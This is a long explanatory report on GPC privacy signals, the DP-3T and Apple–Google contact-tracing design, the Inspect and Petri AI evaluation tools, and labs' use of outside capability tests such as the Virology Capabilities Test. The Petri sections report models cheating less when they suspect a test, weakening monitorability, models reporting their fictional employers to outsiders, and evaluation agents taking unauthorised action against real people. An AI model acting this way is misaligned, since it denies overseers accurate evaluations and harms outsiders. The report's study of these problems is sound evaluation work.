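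Even with limited browser support, GPC already produces many opt-out requests. Amazon reported about 349.5 million opt-out requests for 2025, most of them from visits with GPC turned on, though one person can generate many requests.

### Whether the law made the difference

In October 2026, the W3C's technical reviewers asked how GPC differed from Do Not Track, and one of them answered that GPC has a law attached to it. The two headers do almost the same thing, and Do Not Track had wider browser support than GPC has had so far, so GPC's greater success can't be due to better code or distribution.

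The best evidence comes from how Google treats the same signal in different places. Its advertising products act on GPC for users in states with applicable laws, and Google has added states as new laws came into force. PPC Land reports that Google added Delaware and Oregon on November 17, 2025, weeks before their requirements began. The signal, its definition and the company receiving it had not changed.

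A clearer definition probably helped as well. California law defines "sell" and "share", whereas the W3C group spent years arguing about what "track" meant. The group did eventually define it, but that gave companies no more reason to act on the signal. The legal terms also left room for argument, but the attorney general had the power to apply them, and in the Sephora case counted an exchange of data for services as a sale.

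GPC was easier for companies to accept than DNT because its narrower scope lets them keep using data they collect on their own sites. Later DNT drafts also let a site collect data about its own visitors, which makes this difference smaller. GPC had publishers among its founders and arrived after a decade of growing concern about tracking, which may have made some companies more willing to cooperate. These advantages can't explain why Google's response depends on the user's state.

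The comparison also shows that the law had to require companies to act on the signal. California's 2013 law only made them describe their response to DNT, so they could keep ignoring it. The CCPA made them act on GPC and let the state fine them if they didn't. Regulators could also check from outside whether a site honoured GPC, which made violations easier to find. GPC's designers gave the law a signal that worked across many sites, but they could not make companies obey it.

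## DP-3T: the contact-tracing design and the Apple–Google system

DP-3T (Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing) is a design for phone apps that warn people who have been near someone with Covid-19. A group of mostly European academics first published it on April 3, 2020. A week later, Apple and Google announced a very similar system that they would build into their phone operating systems. Most European countries and many US states used the companies' system, and the companies decided how it worked until they shut it down in 2023.

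Contact tracers normally ask infected people who they have been close to, and then warn those contacts. In March 2020 there were too many cases for this, and patients couldn't name the strangers who had sat near them on a bus. Phones could help by broadcasting short Bluetooth messages and recording those from other phones nearby. Signal strength gives a rough idea of the distance between phones, and the phones don't need to record their location.

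A central record of who has been near whom would also be a powerful surveillance tool. Singapore's TraceTogether, an early Bluetooth app released in March 2020, used a central server that could link the app's data to individual users. The government later let the police use that data for law enforcement.

### How DP-3T warns a contact

Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, describe several versions of the design. In the first, each phone makes a new secret key every day by putting the previous day's key through a one-way function H:

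keyₜ = H(keyₜ₋₁)

Anyone who has Monday's key can calculate Tuesday's, but not Sunday's. The phone generates a batch of random-looking identifiers from each daily key. If it changes identifier every 15 minutes, it needs 96 a day.

Suppose Marta and Jonas both have the app and sit next to each other on a train for half an hour on Tuesday. Marta falls ill on Wednesday and tests positive on Friday.

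1. During the journey, Marta's phone broadcasts two or three of Tuesday's identifiers. Jonas's phone stores them with the date and signal strength.
2. On Friday the health authority confirms Marta's result and authorises her to report it through the app.
3. Marta agrees, and her phone uploads Monday's key to a server, because she may have been contagious before her symptoms began. The phone then switches to a new random key so that nobody can use the old one to follow her.
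4. Jonas's phone regularly downloads the keys of people who have tested positive. It calculates Marta's Tuesday key from her Monday key, recreates all 96 identifiers and finds the ones it heard on the train.
5. The app estimates Jonas's exposure from the signal strength and the length of the contact. If the risk is high enough, it warns him.

The server never receives data showing that Marta and Jonas met. The health authority doesn't hear about Jonas unless he contacts it. Phones also send fake uploads, so someone watching Marta's internet connection can't be sure that she has tested positive.

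This version protects Jonas better than Marta. Once her key is public, someone who has recorded Bluetooth signals in several places can tell which came from the same infected person, and may be able to identify her. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) objected that DP-3T therefore revealed too much about infected users. It also cited the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay's argument that decentralised systems create new ways to attack privacy.

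The DP-3T team soon added a version that gives each identifier its own random seed, which makes Marta's identifiers much harder to link to one another. She can also leave out periods she wants to keep private, such as Friday night, but everyone's phone has to download more data. A later hybrid version reduces the download by using one random seed for each two- or four-hour period.

### The centralised alternative

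In a centralised system like Singapore's, the server creates the identifiers and can link each one to a user. When Marta tests positive, her phone uploads the identifiers it has received from other phones. The server finds Jonas's among them and warns him.

The server can then combine uploads from many patients into a map of who spends time with whom, including people who never tested positive. Troncoso and colleagues argue that removing names from the map gives little protection, because its owner can match it against other information about people's relationships. Anyone with the server's keys could also identify people from Bluetooth signals recorded in the street.

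Some governments wanted a central server because it would give health workers information that DP-3T was meant to withhold. Inquirer's *Apple, Google release technology for pandemic apps* reports complaints that the companies' privacy rules would be a hindrance because they kept this information from health workers. British officials wanted to warn contacts as soon as someone reported symptoms, without waiting for a test. They thought a central server would help them detect false reports and improve the formula for estimating risk. These were reasonable aims early in an epidemic, when tests were scarce and nobody knew how well Bluetooth would work.

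Troncoso and colleagues replied that this was the wrong time to combine an untested warning system with data collection for research. They also chose not to look for places where infections were concentrated, because that would require location data. In May 2020 they removed data sharing for research from the design's goals.

The disagreement split PEPP-PT, a European project that included both approaches, and DP-3T's members left it. More than 300 scientists from over 25 countries then signed a joint statement that listed DP-3T among several approaches that protected privacy. The signatories warned that supporters of centralised systems were pressing Apple and Google to let apps collect more data from their phones, and noted that the European Parliament had backed decentralised designs on April 17.

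### Apple and Google's version

Apple (2020) announced the joint project on April 10, promising to make privacy and security "central to the design". The companies later named the system Exposure Notification. As in DP-3T, phones broadcast changing identifiers, infected people publish their keys, and other phones check for matches on the device.

The designs differed mainly in how they created the keys:

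| Design | Date in 2020 | Source of each key |
|---|---|---|
| DP-3T, first version | April 3 | The previous day's key |
| Apple–Google, first version | April 10 | A permanent key on the phone |
| Apple–Google, revised | Late April | A new random key each day |
| DP-3T, hybrid version | May 25 | A new random key every few hours |

On its project page, DP-3T called Apple and Google's proposal "very similar" to its own early design and urged them to adopt its later privacy improvements. It had made this request by April 13, according to a timeline by PETRAS (2020), a British research centre. Troncoso and colleagues describe the Apple–Google system as a special case of their hybrid version in which each key lasts a day. They recommended keys lasting two or four hours so that fewer of an infected person's movements could be linked, but the companies kept the daily key.

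The companies' system was more private than DP-3T's own app in one respect. It never showed apps or users the identifiers it had received, which made it harder for a curious person to work out which of their contacts was infected.

### How much DP-3T influenced the companies

The DP-3T team was in contact with Apple before the announcement. According to AppleInsider's *Profile of Apple-Google contact tracing API reveals how project started*, which summarises a Swiss newspaper profile, team member Edouard Bugnion used his contacts in California to reach Apple, and the company called him back on March 21. Bugnion had been VMware's first chief technology officer. He explained that the app needed Apple to relax its Bluetooth restrictions. By April 5, Apple was willing to put resources into the project. Bugnion later said his team had become "one of their main partners".

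The companies had also started their own work. According to 9to5Mac's *CNBC details how Apple + Google partnership for COVID-19 contact tracing came to be*, Apple's Myoung Cha already had a small contact-tracing team, code-named Bubble, when Bugnion's concerns reached him. Its engineers favoured a decentralised design early on. Google had a similar project called Apollo.

Covid Watch, a nonprofit working with Stanford University, also claimed influence. It published Bluetooth code on March 17, before DP-3T's first paper, and met Apple and Google in the two weeks before their announcement. It called their plan "nearly identical" to its own protocol. Scott Leibrand, a co-founder of the related project CoEpi, told Morris (2020), in *Researchers working on ‘contact tracing’ say they welcome Apple and Google’s help*, that he thought several teams had arrived at almost the same design independently,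 and that it was unclear which of them had influenced the companies.

Google did little to settle the matter when it acknowledged, in general terms, the work of "public health authorities, universities, and NGOs" in written evidence to the UK Parliament.

The technical details don't settle it either. The companies' first version didn't use DP-3T's most distinctive feature, the chain of daily keys. Their revised version used random keys, which brought it closer to DP-3T's later designs, but random keys are a common choice in cryptography.

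DP-3T's clearest contribution was probably explaining to Apple why an ordinary app would not be enough, with a serious plan and a group of respected cryptographers to support the case. This may have made the Apple–Google project happen sooner. The evidence that DP-3T persuaded the companies to choose a decentralised design is weaker, since Apple's engineers already preferred one and other groups were also recommending it. Without the companies' internal records, outsiders cannot tell what they would have built if DP-3T had not existed.

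### Bluetooth and the governments' change of course

A contact-tracing app has to work while the phone is in someone's pocket, but iPhones restrict what apps can do over Bluetooth in the background. A developer quoted in the BBC's *Apple and Google accelerate coronavirus contact tracing apps plan* said an app in the background could broadcast or listen only occasionally, with no guarantee of how often. NDTV (2020) reported that without Apple and Google's technology, government apps might work only while the screen was unlocked.

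These limits also applied to DP-3T's own app. Carmela Troncoso, who led the project, said in a later talk that the app needed Apple's involvement to run in the background. Saving battery power and making iPhones work with Android phones required both Apple and Google.

Apple and Google gave health authorities a way around the Bluetooth restriction, but only for decentralised apps. MacRumors' *Germany Now Favors Apple-Google Contact Tracing API Over Home-Grown Solution* (2020) reports that France asked Apple to remove the restriction so that its centralised app could work properly. Apple did not remove it. Keith Enright, Google's chief privacy officer, told IAPP that Google had "pushed back hard" and considered it essential to process the data on people's own phones.

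On April 26, Germany abandoned a system that would have given its health authorities central control of the data. NDTV reported that the country would use the decentralised approach instead. Ireland and Italy soon made similar choices. Britain did not switch until June 18, after a trial on the Isle of Wight. The government's own app had detected about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. A version based on the Apple–Google system detected 99% of both, although it was worse at judging distance. France kept its centralised app.

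The British results show the effect of the phone makers' rules, but not that central matching was technically unworkable, because Apple could have given centralised apps the same Bluetooth access as decentralised ones. Public criticism may have influenced some governments, especially Germany's, but DP-3T's supporters had no power like Apple's to make a rival app fail.

The designers later counted more than 40 apps in Europe and the Americas that used the companies' system, with at least 90 million downloads. This adoption made the system a de facto standard within months. WhatsApp had also adopted an outside group's protocol, but only for its own service, whereas Apple and Google's decision affected nearly every health authority that wanted an app.

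DP-3T's published code was also useful. The Swiss software company Ubique built a working prototype at a hackathon, joined DP-3T and helped develop SwissCovid. On May 25, SwissCovid became the first app to use the Apple–Google system, initially with a small pilot group.

### Infections averted in England and Wales

In the best-known study of the system's effect, Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated that the NHS COVID-19 app prevented between about 100,000 and 900,000 infections from its launch in England and Wales on September 24, 2020, to the end of that year. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* also reports this range. About 28% of the population used the app regularly, and it sent 1.7 million warnings.

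The range is wide because it combines two methods:

- A model started from the number of warnings and the share of warned people who later tested positive, about 6%. It then used assumptions about how many people stayed at home and how many others they would have infected. Its central estimate was 284,000 infections averted, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000.
- A statistical comparison looked at whether neighbouring areas with similar populations had fewer cases if more people used the app. Its central estimate was 594,000, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000.

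The model depends on how honestly people reported their behaviour. The comparison could be misleading if people in areas with high use were also more careful in other ways, and the researchers adjusted for some of these differences but couldn't rule them out. Since both methods found a substantial effect, the app probably prevented many infections, even if the true number was near the bottom of the range.

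*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) estimated that contact tracing through the app prevented about one million infections in its first year, with a range of 450,000 to 1.4 million. The researchers were not fully independent of the app, since their affiliations include the UK Health Security Agency, which ran it, and Zühlke Engineering, which helped build it.

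Results elsewhere were often worse. Canadians had reported only about 57,000 positive tests through their app by February 2022. For a warning to prevent an infection, the infected person and their contact must both use the app, and their phones must detect the contact. The infected person must then get a prompt diagnosis and report it, and the contact must change their behaviour. If each of these six steps happens 80% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

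None of these studies compares decentralised apps with centralised ones that had the same access to Bluetooth. They are evidence that the system was useful, but not that DP-3T's design prevented more infections than a centralised one would have.

### The companies' control

Apple and Google decided which health authorities could use the system and normally allowed each country one app. They also banned these apps from collecting location data. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the NHS app that would have asked infected people to upload a list of places where they had checked in. The rule protected privacy, but it also let two companies overrule an elected government's health service on public health.

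Bambauer and Ray, who worked on pandemic technology in the United States, argued that institutions had put individual privacy ahead of tools that could have curbed the pandemic. They noted that Apple and Google allowed only a handful of apps to use their system.

The companies' technical choices also limited the apps. Early versions gave an app only a summary of its user's contacts, and it couldn't easily add up exposure over a day. The Swiss, Spanish, Portuguese and Estonian apps worked around this by making repeated requests, which delayed some warnings by up to eight hours. People with older iPhones, such as the iPhone 6, had to wait until December 2020 to take part. Apple and Google did respond to some requests, agreeing in April 2020 to supply Bluetooth power levels and let health authorities set their own thresholds for a warning.

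DP-3T's designers could suggest changes but could not make them. In practice, as Troncoso wrote on a 2021 slide, "Google and Apple decide".

The designers had also asked both companies to allow an external audit of their code. A flaw in Android later showed why this was important. Phones were writing the identifiers they sent and received to a system log that some preinstalled apps could read. A company with access to these logs could have worked out that a user had tested positive or been near someone who had. AppCensus, a firm that tests app privacy, reported the problem to Google in February 2021. When the flaw became public that April, Google said it had started releasing a fix several weeks earlier. Nobody found evidence that anyone had collected the data, but the privacy of DP-3T's contact records had depended on software its designers couldn't inspect.

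Leith and Farrell (2020), in *Contact Tracing App Privacy*, had already found a different problem on Android. The health authorities' own apps generally behaved well, but Google Play Services, which ran the tracing system, contacted Google about every 20 minutes and sent details such as the phone's serial number. These details gave Google information about the apps' users, though they did not include contact records.

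The central protection still survived. Matching stayed on people's phones, and governments did not get a database of contacts. Liberties, a European civil rights group, found no known case of mass surveillance through Europe's contact-tracing apps after about a year. It gave some of the credit to DP-3T's developers, Apple and Google, but noted that nobody had verified the companies' privacy commitments.

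In 2022, DP-3T's designers looked back on the project as proof that a useful app could work at scale without collecting data that others could abuse. They thought the long debate over protocols had covered only a small part of the problem. Many health services struggled to give infected people the codes they needed to report a positive test, and the resulting delays made the apps less useful. Few people could check how the apps worked, so many still distrusted them on privacy grounds, which surprised the designers.

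They acknowledged that Apple and Google had very quickly brought money, engineers and a common standard, but regretted that the two companies could decide which apps existed and how those apps worked. For the next emergency, they recommended that governments develop more of their own software and that phone makers give up some control over what apps can do.

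## Inspect and Petri: shared software for testing AI models

Inspect is free software for running tests on AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, released it in May 2024, and two well-known evaluation groups have since switched to it from their own tools. Petri is more specialised: it uses one AI model to probe another for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026. Inspect has become a shared tool among outside evaluators, but there is much less evidence that labs use it.

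### What evaluation software does

To test an AI model, somebody has to write software that sends it questions, collects and marks its answers, and keeps a record. Some models work as agents that can run commands and use tools over many steps. To test an agent, the software also has to give it a computer to work on and stop it from damaging anything else.

Each team used to write its own testing software. Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, ran tens of thousands of samples on its own small framework. METR built Vivaria, a tool its staff shared through a central server.

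Much of this work overlapped. METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024) explains that METR's tool and Inspect could both run agents on tasks, show each step in a browser and let a person attempt the same task. But they used different formats and terms. METR's "task" was roughly Inspect's "sample", and Inspect used "task" for a group of samples. A team that wanted to use another team's test often had to convert it first, which Apollo had found "quite painful" in earlier collaborations.

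### A small test in Inspect

The software's manual, AISI's *Inspect*, describes a test as having three main parts: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Its first example is the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to see whether someone can keep track of what other people believe. In one of the stories, Hannah and Noah are on a patio, where there is a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for it.

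1. The dataset supplies the story, the question and the target answer, "pantry".
2. The solver gets an answer from the model in three steps. It tells the model to reason before answering, sends the prompt and collects the reply, and then has the model criticise and revise that reply.
3. The scorer compares the final reply with the target. The reply may be a whole paragraph, so this example uses an AI model to decide whether it contains the right answer.
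4. Inspect saves the run in a log, where a researcher can see the overall score and read individual samples.

The researcher can run the same test on another company's model by changing one name in the command. If the test asked a model to repair a computer program, Inspect could run the model's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine. The Sally-Anne test doesn't need this protection because the model only writes text.

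Other groups can extend Inspect without changing its main code. The add-ons AISI lists include Docent, Transluce's tool for searching records of agents' work, and sandboxes for several cloud systems.

### Why Apollo and METR switched

Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, was an unusually experienced software builder who had founded RStudio, a company whose software many data scientists use. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025) describes how he created Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

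Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months before deciding to build all its new tests on it. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives the arguments for and against the switch. The arguments against were that a general tool would be more complicated than one written for Apollo's own needs, that its maintainers might be slow to add features, and that converting old tests could take weeks. Apollo also disagreed with part of the design, because its own framework prioritized type safety, a way of catching certain programming errors early, and Inspect did not.

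Apollo accepted these drawbacks mainly because Inspect could already handle the tests it was running and Inspect's developers were very responsive. They often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and they added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo also trusted the team to maintain the software for at least a few years, and hoped that other evaluators would adopt it, which would make tests easier to share.

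AISI later wrote that Apollo had switched to Inspect because of features that would have taken Apollo months to build, "specifically secure agent sandboxes and interpretability tooling". But Apollo had given these as examples of features it expected Inspect to add, so its decision relied partly on the maintainers delivering them. Apollo also got quick help from Inspect's developers, whereas The Update Framework's builders had to wait for PyPI's volunteers.

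In August 2024, METR was considering turning Vivaria into a program that would coordinate many copies of Inspect. It later decided to move its own work to Inspect and reduce development of Vivaria, and METR's *Vivaria* now recommends Inspect for new projects. METR then built *Hawk*, a platform that runs Inspect tests on many cloud machines at once and stores the results in a shared database. Hawk is also free, and METR was still updating it in October 2026.

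Both organisations replaced working software they had written themselves with AISI's code, which is strong evidence that Inspect changed how they work. They also benefited immediately, because each could stop maintaining features that someone else was willing to maintain.

By mid-2026 more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's main code, and a companion collection, Inspect Evals, offered more than 200 ready-made tests. On June 18, 2026, AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which describes the rest of the system it uses to test advanced models. The Playbook has five layers:

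- Evaluate covers the testing framework itself.
- Isolate explains how to contain a model, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- Connect manages researchers' access to AI companies' models, including costs and records for audits.
- Run provides the machines, data and computing power that researchers work with.
- Scale covers running the largest downloadable models on supercomputers.

AISI suggests that other organisations could use the five layers as a design for "building their own AISI". The Playbook is thus aimed mainly at people who want to test models independently, and would be less useful to a lab that already has this infrastructure.

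### Inspect inside the labs

When it released the Playbook, AISI said Inspect's users included Apollo, METR, and government institutions besides itself, but it named no lab. It also said that "companies" had used the software, and Allaire had intended it partly for labs. Inspect's manual explains how to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, but that isn't evidence that these companies use Inspect themselves. Inspect sends questions to their services, which anyone with an account can do.

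The best evidence that a lab uses Inspect comes from Petri. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains that Petri is built on Inspect and uses Inspect's commands and logs. Anthropic says Petri has been part of the alignment assessment, a check for harmful tendencies, of every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Anthropic used the public version, its release tests ran partly on Inspect, a British government tool. But Anthropic also has internal auditing tools, so it is unclear how much of this testing ran on Inspect.

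The evidence for other labs is weaker. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) write that labs increasingly rely on tools "such as Petri" and cite system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI, among other reports. But one of the OpenAI cards dates from December 2024, ten months before Petri's release. The paper also describes Gram, a similar framework for agents based on Google's Gemini models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing among its methods, alongside fixed tests and monitoring. A lab can do all of this with its own software, so using a similar method isn't evidence that it adopted the shared tool.

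Labs probably have less to gain from switching to Inspect than Apollo did. They have more engineers, their software already fits their own systems, and they don't need to exchange tests with outsiders as often. Inspect can still influence labs that never install it, because AISI, Apollo and METR use it to test those labs' models, but this testing doesn't necessarily change the labs' own practice.

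### How Petri audits a model

Researchers who want to know whether a model will deceive people usually have to write a scenario, create fake emails and tools to go with it, run the model and read the results. Petri gives most of this work to other AI models. The researcher writes a short instruction called a seed, and three models then play different roles:

- The auditor invents the details of the scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools.
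- The target is the model under test.
- The judge reads the conversation and scores the target's behaviour.

One built-in seed, for example, is a single paragraph about sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. The auditor uses it to invent the user, write the target's background instructions and start a conversation of up to 30 turns. If the target responds sensibly, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. The judge then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy, and cites the messages that support each score. Petri has more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, and running the full set typically takes a few hours.

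For the original release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" and said the comparison was harder to interpret because Sonnet 4.5's outputs tended to include speculation about whether it was in a test.

The individual conversations were sometimes more informative than the scores. When auditors placed models inside fictional companies, some models tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. They occasionally did so even when the company was doing something harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic thought the models might be following a familiar kind of story instead of consistently trying to prevent harm. A researcher who looked only at how often each model reported its employer could miss this.

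AISI used a pre-release version of Petri to build some of its own tests of Sonnet 4.5, and later made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Petri therefore went from a lab to a government body, whereas this strategy usually involves labs adopting tools built by outside groups.

### The handover to Meridian Labs

Anthropic had a conflict of interest as long as it controlled a test that ranked its own models against competitors'. Its *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) reduced one part of this problem by using auditor models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and judge models from those two companies and Google. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got similar scores, the best in the comparison. Using judges from several companies makes the scores less likely to favour one company's models, but Anthropic still chose the default scenarios.

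In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs because it wanted the tool to be independent of any lab, so that others would accept its results as neutral. Anthropic compared the move to its earlier donation of another project to the Linux Foundation. Allaire is a founder at Meridian, so the organisation's leaders already knew the software Petri runs on. Meridian now collaborates on the public version with AISI's Red Team, which probes AI systems for weaknesses.

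Version 3 of Petri, released at the same time, separated the auditor from the target so users can change either one more easily. It also works with Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic. Petri tests for many kinds of bad behaviour, while Bloom measures one chosen behaviour in depth.

Meridian can decide what goes into the public version of Petri, but Anthropic can still choose which scenarios to use on its own models and what to do about the results. Rival labs may now find Petri easier to trust, but they have no new obligation to run it.

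Anthropic did not mention funding when it announced the handover, but it has continued to support work on Petri. It supplied most of the computing power for Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments to make it more realistic, and one of the two senior researchers was an Anthropic employee. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for several other researchers. Kai Fronsdal, first author on the original Petri release, has since worked at both AISI and Meridian.

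These connections probably help Meridian maintain Petri, because the people who know it best are still involved. They also make the tool less independent of Anthropic than a change of owner might suggest. Let's Encrypt also depended on technology companies, but it had several sponsors with different interests.

OpenAI has a comparable link with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that maintains free safety software. In *ROOST*, Surman and Bdeir of Mozilla write that the nonprofit grew out of research at Columbia University and is backed by large technology companies and philanthropies. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two downloadable models that check content against a policy the user writes. ROOST helped test them and started a community for their users. This arrangement mainly gives smaller organisations tools that big companies already have, so it spreads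 OpenAI's methods more than it changes what OpenAI does.

### When models suspect a test

A shared test can become less useful even if its code keeps working, because newer models are getting better at recognising tests. A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with real users.

AISI has been tracking this trend. In one test before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Considering the possibility isn't the same as being sure, but at that rate it is hard to assume the model took the scenario at face value. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly American levels within a few months.

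This awareness can make a model look safer than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere.

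Tests can also make models look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), writing for OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect purposes having opposite effects.

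These two results may be compatible, because peralice's extra line mentioned both the benchmark and what it measured. Together they mean a tester can't correct for awareness by assuming every model is a little less safe than its score. The score may be too high or too low, depending on what the model infers the tester wants.

### Making Petri more realistic

Petri's developers have tried several times to make its tests harder for models to recognize. In January 2026 they rewrote many seeds, adding specific names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent. They also added a realism filter, which checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that seem implausible for revision. On Claude models, the rewritten seeds reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 21.7%, the filter by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%.

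The improvement also made opportunities to misbehave appear later in the conversation, among ordinary material, and some models did not detect them. A lower score for some kinds of misbehaviour could therefore mean that the model had not detected the opportunity. The filter is off by default in the current version.

A standard audit gives the target invented instructions and tools. Dish, an add-on from Meridian and AISI, instead runs the target inside a real coding program, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, with the same instructions and tools it would have when working for a customer (Meridian Labs, *Dish*).

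Ahlqvist and colleagues tested Dish along with a second method, critique refinement, in which the auditor writes several versions of each action and a copy of the target picks the one that looks most like real use. To measure the result, they showed the target a record of an audit and a record of a real conversation, and asked which was more realistic. If the target couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit about half the time.

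| Target | Audits judged more realistic, standard Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Dish also helped in coding tests, raising the figure from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Even the improved audits were usually easy to distinguish from real use. In a separate experiment on three Claude models, standard audits won 66% of comparisons with the small Haiku 4.5, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7. A test that seems realistic to a weaker model can be obvious to a stronger one, so the developers may have to repeat this work for each new generation of models.

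With critique refinement, the auditor sometimes drifts from the behaviour it was supposed to test as it tries to be more realistic, especially when GPT-5.5 provides the feedback. The method also lets a copy of the target model influence the target's examination. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that models exploited this, but did not investigate it in detail.

It is also hard to know whether such fixes have worked. Researchers usually count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, but a model can suspect this without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. If models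 reveal less in their reasoning, they may mention tests less often while still suspecting them just as much.

Real data could help, but labs have much more of it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) says that Anthropic started some audits of its Mythos 5 model from selected records of its own staff's coding sessions. The paper's own audits used a similar method with public coding sessions. An outside group can copy the technique, but it may not have recent, private examples of how people use the newest models. Anthropic could therefore have a more realistic version of an audit than Meridian can offer everyone else.

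### The cost of upkeep

Frequent changes also make results harder to compare. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri's auditor generates much of the scenario anew in every run, so two runs of the same seed may test different things. When new seeds and filters are added, a model may score better than last year's version partly because the test changed. Researchers can keep an old version of the test for comparison, but newer models are more likely to recognise it.

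Arcadia Impact, which maintains Inspect Evals, asked donors for $50,000 in temporary funding in about September 2025, when the collection had more than 90 tests. The maintainers said they needed the money to continue operating, although the sum is small compared with a lab's budget. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* argues that people would otherwise have to rely on unmaintained code from separate research projects.

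Even a government body can find it hard to keep testing safe. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had used internet access to take unauthorised action against real people. AISI had given the agents that access to match the tools a real attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most testing around the start of October, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

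## Outside-built capability tests in AI labs' release reports

AI labs regularly run safety tests that outside groups wrote and publish the scores in their system cards. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI have all reported results on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. The labs usually run such tests themselves and decide how to respond to a high score. METR, by contrast, runs its own research-engineering tasks on unreleased models. In early 2026 it also examined the AI systems that four companies were using internally.

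### From outside questions to a system card

A capability test measures what a model can do, even if its developer has trained it to refuse. Labs mainly use these tests to look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic described its testing of Claude Mythos 5 in a June 2026 system card. For VCT, the process works roughly like this:

1. The outside group writes the questions and has human experts answer them, which gives a score for comparison.
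2. Anthropic connects the questions to its own testing software.
3. Staff run the test on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no training to refuse harmful requests. A refusal would otherwise count as a wrong answer and make the model look less capable.
4. They compare the result with a level that Anthropic has chosen. It considers a VCT score notable if it reaches the experts' average.
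5. Specialists weigh the score with other evidence, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision about the level of risk.
6. Anthropic publishes the score in the system card.

SecureBio doesn't need access to the model at any stage. This makes the arrangement easy for a lab to accept, because the lab keeps control of its unreleased product and the schedule. But without access, SecureBio can't check whether the lab ran the test well.

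### The Virology Capabilities Test

VCT measures whether a model can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. A question might describe an experiment that went wrong, often with an image, and ask for the cause. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the test's writers wanted questions whose answers nobody could find online. Many depend on tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up at work and rarely write down. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material.

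Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The score is low partly because an answer counts only if it identifies every correct statement in a list. Among recent AI models, Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%, and xAI's Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% on the questions without images.

Ho and Berg consider VCT the most informative of the three public tests labs used most often, because it covers practical knowledge relevant to making viruses. They still doubt that a score on written questions shows how much a model would help a real attacker. An attacker would also need manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory, and VCT measures neither.

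### The WMDP benchmark

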